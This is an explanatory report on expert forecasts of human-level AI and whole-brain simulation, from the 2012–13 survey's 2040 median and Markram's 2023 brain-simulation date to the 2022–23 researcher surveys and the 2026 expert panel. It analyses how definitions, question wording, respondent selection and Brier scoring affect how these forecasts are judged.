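# Forecasts of human-level AI and whole-brain simulation: what was predicted in the 2010s and what happened

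## What was predicted, and how a dated forecast can be judged

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a system that matches people across most or all kinds of work. Researchers have long tried to predict when it will arrive. In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues on the question. Some neuroscientists separately aim to reproduce the brain in a computer. In the 2010s, researchers in each field made a prominent prediction that named a year.

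In a poll of 170 researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013, the prediction was an even chance of human-level AI by about 2040, as Müller and Bostrom (2016) described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. 2040 is thirteen years away, and the experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) still placed human-level AI in the future.

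In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Henry Markram (2012) proposed a "complete simulation of the human brain", and an accompanying chart gave 2023 as the completion date. The European Union funded the plan as the Human Brain Project. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* reported that the project ended after ten years without building the simulation.

Markram's prediction clearly did not come true by the date he gave. The 2040 forecast is harder to judge, partly because forecasters have meant different things by "human-level AI".

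### Definitions of human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they thought it was elusive and likely to put respondents off. They used a new term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and defined it in terms of jobs. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues kept the term for their 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers but made the definition more demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel made forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term that companies and forecasters now mostly use, and used a different threshold from either survey.

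| Source | Term | What the machine must do | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | None |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | HLMI | "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", unaided | Cheaper than people |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI | "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee" in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks | Up to five times the cost of human labour |

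A machine might do every kind of desk work better than nine in ten professionals, but cost twice as much as they do and be unable to do manual work. If a company sold it, it would be AGI by the 2026 definition. It would not be HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because it does no manual work and costs more than people. Whether it would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition depends on how one counts professions. They later conceded that it might have been better to say whether "most" in their definition meant most professions on a list or the professions that most working people do.

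The result reverses for a set of robots and programs that does 60% of all professions, including plumbing and nursing, exactly as well as an average worker. This set meets Müller and Bostrom's definition on a straightforward reading, but it fails the 2026 test, which requires better than 90th-percentile work in every office job. The definitions therefore can't be ranked from easiest to hardest. A date of 2040 from the 2012–13 poll and a date of 2050 from the 2026 panel refer to different events, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure how opinion has moved.

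The term AGI does not by itself specify what a system must be able to do, because definitions differ. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that could do essentially any work that would otherwise need human intelligence, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. Some recent definitions leave out jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, would compare a system with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier DeepMind framework treats physical ability as adding to generality but does not require it. By standards like these, being unable to lift a box would not disqualify the desk-work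 machine, but a poor long-term memory might.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects the economy. The 2026 panel's definition requires a commercial product, so a laboratory could have a system with the required abilities for some time before it counted. Definitions are easily confused, and Sarma and colleagues themselves attribute Müller and Bostrom's wording to a later survey by Grace and colleagues.

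### Simulating a brain and emulating one

Markram's prediction has a similar problem, because "brain simulation" ordinarily means any computer model of brain tissue, at any level of detail, whether or not it does what the tissue does. "Whole-brain emulation" is a stricter term for a model of an entire brain that is faithful enough to behave as that brain would.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" more narrowly, to mean a system that matches the brain's outputs by any means. An emulation produces the same outputs by running the same internal processes, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory that never went into the diary, it would probably make something up. An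 emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Markram promised something close to an emulation, a single model that accurately reproduced the brain from the whole organ down to its molecules. He accepted, though, that the supercomputers he expected around 2020 could not run a human brain in molecular detail. He also wrote that a model of a newborn's brain would have to match a baby's abilities and limits, for instance by grasping the numbers 1, 2 and 3 but no higher ones. The chart that gave the date, headed "More Computer = More Brain", plotted computing speed and memory rather than accuracy or behaviour. It ran from a single neuron in 2005 through a rodent brain in 2014 to a human brain in 2023.

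Neuron count alone is not enough to judge Markram's forecast. In October 2005, before Markram wrote, Eugene Izhikevich finished running a model with 100 billion neurons, slightly more than a human brain has, and nobody took the result for a working brain. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes him as saying that one second of activity took 50 days to compute.

A neuron fires or stays silent according to the signals that reach it, so what a network does depends on which cells connect to which, how strongly, and how those strengths change with experience. A model can have the right number of cells, and even realistic ones, and still get all of this wrong. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung gave Markram credit for the realism of the neurons in his earlier Blue Brain project, but objected that there was no wiring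 map of the cortex to show how to connect them.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a full-sized model can still differ from a brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and estimated the wiring from scans of one man's head, which show bundles of fibres but not the direction in which signals travel. The model's neurons had at most about 1,000 inputs each on average, while real neurons can have 10,000, and the connections did not change with learning. The researchers then tuned the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals followed the man's own scans, and at rest the two correlated closely, at 0.93. However, they did the tuning on a network of 200 million neurons, and found that much larger networks with the same structure gave highly consistent signals. If a network 430 times smaller does as well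 on a test, then passing that test is weak evidence that the full-sized model works like a brain.

A test of behaviour would be more informative. Asterisk's *we can must and will simulate nematode brains* proposes one for a simulated roundworm with about 300 neurons. The simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as the real worm would, and keep doing so without its errors accumulating.

### Dates and probabilities

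A single date is easy to mark. Markram's chart named a year and an object, the year came, and the object did not exist.

The 2040 figure, by contrast, comes from a question about probability. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Together they roughly describe a probability distribution spread over more than half a century, with 2040 as its midpoint. Someone who held exactly those views would think HLMI as likely to arrive after 2040 as before it.

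Such a distribution also changes as years go by without the event, even if nothing else happens. Of the 50 percentage points that lay before 2040, 10 lay before 2022. Once 2022 had passed without HLMI, the chance of its arriving by 2040 became

(0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.44.

The forecast therefore now implies slightly less than even odds for 2040, without accounting for what AI systems have learned to do since it was made.

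The median expert on the 2026 panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. If we treat these medians as one person's opinion, the overall chance of AGI is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, by 2039. So 2050 is the panel's even-chance year only if AGI is assumed to arrive.

### Scoring forecasts

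A forecast can be scored only once it is resolved, meaning that its outcome is known. Resolving it requires a rule for deciding the outcome. The 2026 panel will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. Müller and Bostrom gave no such rule with their definition of HLMI, so people in 2040 may well disagree about whether HLMI has arrived.

With enough resolved forecasts one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. A common measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

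Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 70% to one that does not, and 20% to another that does not. The squared differences between p and o are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so the score is their average, 0.18. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

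A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If half of all events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely, and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who sorts the same events into 80% and 20% groups, and gets those frequencies right, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.16, because the Brier score also rewards separating likely events from unlikely ones.

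### What a single event can show

The 2040 forecast gave HLMI even odds, so its score under the formula will be 0.25 whether HLMI exists by then, (0.5 − 1)², or does not, (0.5 − 0)². The score therefore cannot show whether the forecast was good or bad. Having 170 respondents does not help, because all their answers are judged against the same event.

Someone who said 90% would risk more, scoring 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Being right would still be weak evidence of skill, because that person gave the event only 1.8 times the probability given by someone who said 50%. The full distribution is slightly easier to test than its midpoint, since arrival after 2075 would count somewhat against it, but arrival in 2030 or 2060 would fit it well. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record in predicting AGI, because it is a one-time event that has not happened.

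That leaves indirect tests, such as checking the nearer-term forecasts that people who forecast human-level AI often make as well. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrower milestones, among them folding laundry and writing a bestseller, and their respondents expected 20 of them within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, precise questions does not guarantee good calibration on long, vague ones. The warning is fair, but if forecasters misjudged the next ten years, there is still little reason to trust them on the next twenty-five.

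A forecast can also be compared with older ones. Müller and Bostrom noted that forecasts of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when the question is asked. The median forecast in their own poll fell 27 years after the poll closed. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 AI predictions and could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

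One can also measure present AI systems against the definitions to see how much is missing. This works better with stated thresholds, like the 2026 panel's, than with a definition that depends on the word "most".

The last test is consistency, which can be checked without knowing the outcome. Forecasters who know something about a date should give roughly the same date when only the wording of the question changes. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would beat people at every task, and others when every occupation could be automated, which is nearly the same question. The two groups' dates for an even chance were more than seventy years apart.

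## Expert surveys of the 2010s and the date of 2040

The date of 2040 came from an online questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent to about 550 people between late 2012 and the spring of 2013. They received 170 replies. Other researchers asked AI specialists similar questions in 2009, 2011, 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019, and most of the resulting dates were later than 2040.

### Who answered in 2012 and 2013

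Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of its members did no technical work, and many doubted claims of easy progress. The second had attended one of two linked AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, and consisted mainly of technical researchers who wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. The third was the membership of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living AI authors, who were older than the average academic.

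| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

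The combined median of 2040 is the same as the median for the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050, so without the AGI group the combined median would have been about 2048 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives a range of 2040–2050, which fits the four groups better than the single year does. The figure of 170 slightly overstates the number of people who replied, because some belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent them one questionnaire but counted their answers once for each group.

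Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the respondents' dates are conditional on that. If a major war stopped research in the 2030s, the forecast would no longer apply and could not be counted as wrong. Anyone who thought such a disruption likely would have given a later date without the assumption.

Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians. Counting "never" as later than any year would change the 50% median little, but it would move the 90% median past 2075, to about the 60th percentile of those who named a year.

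Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years. No answer could be earlier than 2012, but a few were centuries ahead, which pulled the mean far beyond the median.

### The surveys before and after

Müller and Bostrom worded their questions so that they could compare the answers with those from earlier polls. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported one such poll, of only 21 people at an AGI conference in 2009. Respondents gave dates for several milestones, including the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for a person. Their median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine passing it were 2020, 2040 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom later got almost exactly the same years for a machine that could do most professions.

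The *AGI-09 Survey* summary from AI Impacts, a research project that collects AI forecasts, adds that some respondents were unsure which Turing test to imagine. The organisers suggested an hour of conversation rather than five minutes, since a chatbot might pass the shorter version by trickery. Respondents also thought that a huge increase in funding, $100 billion on most of the forms, would change their predicted dates by only a few years.

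Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 replies for their *Machine Intelligence Survey* at a conference that their Oxford institute held in January 2011. They asked when machines would be able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Individual answers for the 50% date ranged from 2030 to 3050.

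The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues was much larger and drew on the mainstream of the field. They contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the average reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45, in 2061. For the automation of every occupation, it reached 50% after 122 years, in 2138.

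Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reused Müller and Bostrom's definition and put their question to 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists, and 548 readers of a news article about a program that had beaten top poker players. The median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists, and 2039 among the readers.

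In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed randomly chosen people at three conferences and got 164 complete replies (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). They asked when AI systems would together be able to do a given share of all tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate for a 50% chance of this was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

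In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conference series that Grace and colleagues had used, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 524 replies and analysed 296, mainly because the other respondents had skipped the forecasting questions. The combined date for human-level AI was 2060.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Event | Even chance by |
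|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | Unknown | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | 41% | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Part of the same sample | | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
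| Walsh, 2017: AI authors | 200 | Not given | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017: roboticists | 101 | Not given | The same | 2065 |
| Walsh, 2017: news readers | 548 | Not applicable | The same | 2039 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 | 40% | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | The same people | | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
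| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 20% | More than 90% of paid tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |

The forecast dates barely depended on how difficult the definitions were. The AI authors Walsh surveyed gave 2061 for a machine that matches typical workers in most professions. Grace's respondents gave the same year for a much harder target, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Zhang and colleagues relaxed Grace's 2016 definition from every task to more than 90% of tasks, and their respondents gave 2060. That was two years later than the 2058 they got for the harder target when they recalculated the 2016 answers by their own method.

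Gruetzemacher's respondents put the harder target 25 years later than the easier one, but they saw both, and the questions came in rising order of difficulty, which encourages later and later dates. People who see only one definition may skip over its details and answer a looser question, such as when AI will be roughly as good as people. If so, differences in definition explain less of the gap between two surveys than one might expect.

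Zhang and colleagues also went back to people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. This group's combined date for the original definition moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

### How the wording moved the dates

Grace and colleagues expected the wording to matter and designed the 2016 survey to measure its effect. They asked half of the respondents, as Müller and Bostrom had, how many years until there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. They asked the other half for the chance of the same event within a fixed number of years. The two forms should give matching answers, since someone who expects the chance to reach 50% in 40 years should answer "50%" when asked about the next 40 years.

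AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians before any curve-fitting, and they differ between the two halves of the respondents. Those asked for a date put a 50% chance of human-level AI 40 years away, while those asked for a probability gave a 30% chance within 40 years.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
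| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 3% |

Depending on the row and column of the table, this survey can be cited for an even chance in 40 years or a 3% chance in 50 years, for two nearly identical events. The answers at 20 years differ by a factor of a thousand.

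The forecasts for tasks and occupations are also inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can also do every occupation better. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than full automation of tasks, but respondents placed it 50 years later by the plain medians and 77 years later by the averaged curves.

Both questions told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible rather than whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The order of the questions is therefore a likelier cause than beliefs about how slowly employers replace staff. Respondents reached the question about all occupations only after dating the automation of four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and naming another that they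 expected to be among the last to be automated, so they already had hard cases in mind.

Their answers about AI research fit this explanation. The median respondent expected an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher in 50 years, ten years later than for automating every task, although AI research is made up of tasks. A post on the blog Slate Star Codex suggested that researchers know their own work in detail and see what would be hard to automate, while they picture writing a bestseller only vaguely. The general question about "every task" does not bring any particular difficulty to mind.

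A 77-year shift from a forecast of 45 years suggests that many respondents made up an answer on the spot. If most had already worked out when to expect human-level AI, a new wording might have moved their dates by only a few years. The median may therefore depend on the wording of the question as well as on what the respondents know. The Slate Star Codex post concluded that it is hard to argue that AI experts have a strong opinion on the matter, though the answers do show how unsure the field is.

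Müller and Bostrom, whose survey produced the 2040 date, asked directly about a general ability and had respondents name years. In 2016 that combination gave the earliest dates. If they had instead asked for the probability of HLMI by 2040, the median answer could well have been below 50%. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019. People who had to name years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who had to name probabilities, though Zhang and colleagues caution that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

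### Enthusiasts and people who did not reply

Walsh objected that Müller and Bostrom had polled too many enthusiasts. People trying to build general intelligence probably expect it sooner than people working on narrow applications such as reading mammograms, and the AGI group was the largest of the four and had the highest response rate. He predicted that other AI and robotics experts would be more cautious, and his results supported this. The readers of the news article gave the forecast closest to Müller and Bostrom's 2040.

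A flaw in the comparison is that Walsh asked about HLMI last, after seven questions about which of 70 occupations machines could take over, and respondents to the 2016 survey gave much later dates after a similar series of questions. But Walsh's readers answered the same questions in the same order and still said 2039, so question order can't be the whole explanation.

The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050, ten years later than the enthusiasts in the AGI group and eleven years earlier than Walsh's AI authors. The choice of respondents seems to explain about half of the gap between 2040 and 2061, although a median from 29 people could easily be off by several years.

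Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the same tendency within a single survey. One of their three conferences was devoted to human-level AI, and its attendees gave earlier dates and narrower ranges for every scenario than attendees of the other two. Responses were very different in a poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which Müller and Bostrom reprint. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of 123 people said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

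AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) points out that AGI researchers are knowledgeable about the subject as well as biased towards optimism. People join a project because they believe in it, and they tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers also work on the problem most closely related to the survey question. Leaving them out would remove some optimism and possibly some expertise, and the surveys offer no way to separate the two.

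The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a similar complaint in 2016 and ran his own poll, which Walsh summarises. Of 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, none expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the poll's results agreed with Müller and Bostrom's. More than half of the most-cited authors had put even a 50% chance of HLMI more than 25 years away, and superintelligence is a more demanding standard. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll and chosen "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe also quoted the opinion of Bostrom, one of the two people behind the 2040 figure, that the survey medians put too little probability on later dates.

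Low response rates can also bias a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and sceptics may see no point in answering. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had spoken at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the Thessaloniki and most-cited groups and pressed them by email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than that group's median, and the one from the Thessaloniki group gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry about non-respondents, but admitted that the sample was tiny. This was hardly a test of that worry, since 25 of the 28 still did not reply.

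Grace and colleagues took more precautions. They kept the survey to 12 minutes, offered payment, and did not mention its subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views on human-level AI had no special reason to open it. They then compared respondents with 399 randomly chosen authors who had not replied. The non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6), but neither citations nor seniority predicted the date a respondent gave, so these differences probably had little effect on the result. The comparison could not test for the most important possible bias, that people who think HLMI is remote may be less likely to fill in a survey once they see what it is about.

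The region where respondents took their first degree did predict the date. Those who took it in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who took it in North America expected it in 74, again by averaged curves. That gap of 44 years is several times larger than any between the medians of Müller and Bostrom's four groups. Respondents and non-respondents came from the two regions in similar proportions, so the gap does not point to bias in who replied. However, it makes "the experts' date" depend heavily on which experts publish at the surveyed conferences.

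### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Knowing how to build AI systems is a different skill from forecasting, and no survey here selected people for a record of accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues raised this problem themselves, citing a long study of political experts, whose predictions were worse than crude extrapolations from past figures. In their own survey, about a third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive.

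Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a more direct sign of inexperience when they asked four questions about events that might happen within about three years, such as the arrival of highly automated cars. Of 157 experts, 41 gave a probability of 0% or 100% to at least one of these events. Practised forecasters avoid both numbers while the outcome is uncertain, because a single surprise would prove them wrong. The experts also disagreed about the present. Their median estimate was that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018, but individual answers to the questions about current and near-term automation ranged from almost none to almost all.

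Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents did better on a short-range question. A month before IBM's Watson computer played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against its human champions, the median respondent gave it a 64.5% chance of winning, and it won. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.13, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, but it was a single near-term prediction about a machine that already existed.

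Grace and colleagues gave three reasons for some confidence in their respondents' forecasts. First, although single breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-term progress has been regular in fields such as computer hardware and solar power, and on some AI tasks, so experts could extrapolate from it. Second, the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's. Third, the survey included nearer milestones, so readers could later check who had been right.

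The second reason is sound but limited. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, such as one respondent's excess optimism and another's excess pessimism, but not errors that everyone shares. A question's wording affects everyone who reads it, so a thousand more respondents would have made the estimate for each version more precise but would not have narrowed the gap between the versions.

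The surveys give little sign that respondents extrapolated. None of the headline dates comes with a stated set of assumptions from which it follows. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first, with 48%, and artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, got 40%. They found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between a person's date for human-level AI and their dates for narrower milestones. The dates should have been correlated if people had based their forecasts of human-level AI on when they expected the narrower milestones.

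The economist Robin Hanson tried to get at a model by asking about the past. He asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10% of the way. At a steady 10% every 20 years, the whole journey takes

20 / 0.10 = 200 years.

The assumptions behind this estimate are visible, so anyone who thinks progress will speed up can change the rate and get an earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked similar questions in 2016 and, according to AI Impacts, did not seem to get such distant dates, though nobody had analysed the answers carefully.

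Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts rather than to produce well-founded predictions, and they recommended repeating the questionnaire to see how opinion changed. The survey measured the opinions of the people who answered it, but quoting 2040 as an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive misuses the result.

### What the 2012–13 answers implied for 2026

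Even a forecast without a model has consequences for the years before its headline date. Müller and Bostrom's combined medians put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. On a straight line between those points the chance rises by 40 percentage points in 18 years. By the end of 2026, four years along, it is

10% + (4/18) × 40% ≈ 19%.

The survey therefore left an 81% chance that 2026 would end without HLMI. Its absence is the expected result and does not count against the forecast. It does push the remaining probability later. The chance of arrival by 2040, which was 44% once 2022 had passed, falls to

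(0.50 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.38.

The new midpoint is the year when the original forecast reaches about 59.5%, which is the 19% that has already passed plus half of the remaining 81%. On a straight line from 50% in 2040 to 90% in 2075, that year is 2048. Someone who held the survey's view in 2013, and has since learned only that HLMI has not arrived, should now move their midpoint from 2040 to 2048.

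How strongly the outcome supports one set of forecasts also depends on what other forecasters said. In the 2016 survey, respondents asked for a probability gave a median chance of 1% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply within ten years, that is, by mid-2026. This is a harder target than the earlier survey's, but setting that difference aside, the 2016 group gave a 99% chance of no HLMI by then and the 2012–13 group gave 81%. The absence of HLMI would therefore be only weak evidence for the later group, favouring it by a ratio of 1.2, whereas its arrival would have favoured the earlier group by 19 to 1.

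Even this comparison depends on the wording of the question. The other half of the 2016 respondents, who were asked to name years, gave a 10% chance of arrival within 15 years. Linear interpolation from zero gives about 7% within ten years, which lowers the ratio for an early arrival from 19 to less than 3.

Donald Michie's 1972 poll is old enough to judge more firmly. He asked 67 colleagues how many years it would take for computers to reach the intelligence of an adult human. According to AI Impacts, fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost another third chose 50 years (2022), and the rest thought it would take longer. The middle answer of 50 years was too short, but it was longer than the typical forecast in the surveys of 2009 to 2013, which goes against the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic.

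## How survey dates moved between 2022 and 2026

The team that ran the 2016 survey repeated it in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. The date by which the surveyed researchers collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In 2026, a standing panel of experts predicted AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI, under a different definition, in about 2030.

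### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the definition of HLMI and the method from 2016, in which half of the respondents name years and half name probabilities. The main change came in 2023, when they contacted authors from three more conferences and a journal, in addition to the two machine-learning conferences they had used in 2016 and 2022.

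| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Publication venues | 2 | 6 |
| Replies | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The new venues probably did not cause the shift. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents had published at one of the two original conferences, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. Chance is also an unlikely cause, because the change in the HLMI date among respondents who named years was statistically significant (p = 0.0001).

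The inconsistencies of 2016 appeared again in both rounds. Respondents in 2023 still put the automation of every occupation 69 years after the automation of every task. Those asked to name years gave HLMI an even chance by 2040, 17 years away, while those asked to name probabilities gave it an even chance by 2057, 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom had also asked for years, and their poll a decade earlier had also produced 2040, though the 2023 group was much larger and more mainstream and was forecasting a harder target.

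Grace and colleagues also tried a calculation like Robin Hanson's, based on past progress in each respondent's own area of AI. The median projection was 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years from the direct question and far from Hanson's 200. The calculation assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

Forecasts of narrower milestones moved much less than the HLMI date. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Nearer dates have less room to move, which explains only part of the difference. The expected wait for HLMI fell by more than a third, from about 38 years to 24. The same proportional cut would have moved a task expected in 2032 two to three years earlier.

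In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, so the best-known date from AI researchers is three years old. Smaller and less typical groups have given much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters who were roughly junior AI professionals worried about the technology's risks. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

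### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who are selected for their record of accurate forecasts. According to the institute's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified through an earlier forecasting tournament, and the rest through their accuracy on a public site for geopolitical forecasts. Over the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 12 minutes for the 2016 survey, and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers.

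Critics have long objected that respondents to expert surveys weren't chosen for their forecasting skill. The panel only partly addresses this objection, because its superforecasters proved their skill on geopolitical questions with much nearer deadlines.

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercial system that does desk work better than nine in ten professionals.

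| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| If it happens: 25% chance by | 2039 | Not given |
| If it happens: 50% chance by | 2050 | 2047 |
| If it happens: 75% chance by | 2065 | Not given |

The year 2050 assumes that agreement comes this century. To find the year with an even chance overall, we need the point where the conditional probability, multiplied by 0.8, equals 0.5:

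0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625.

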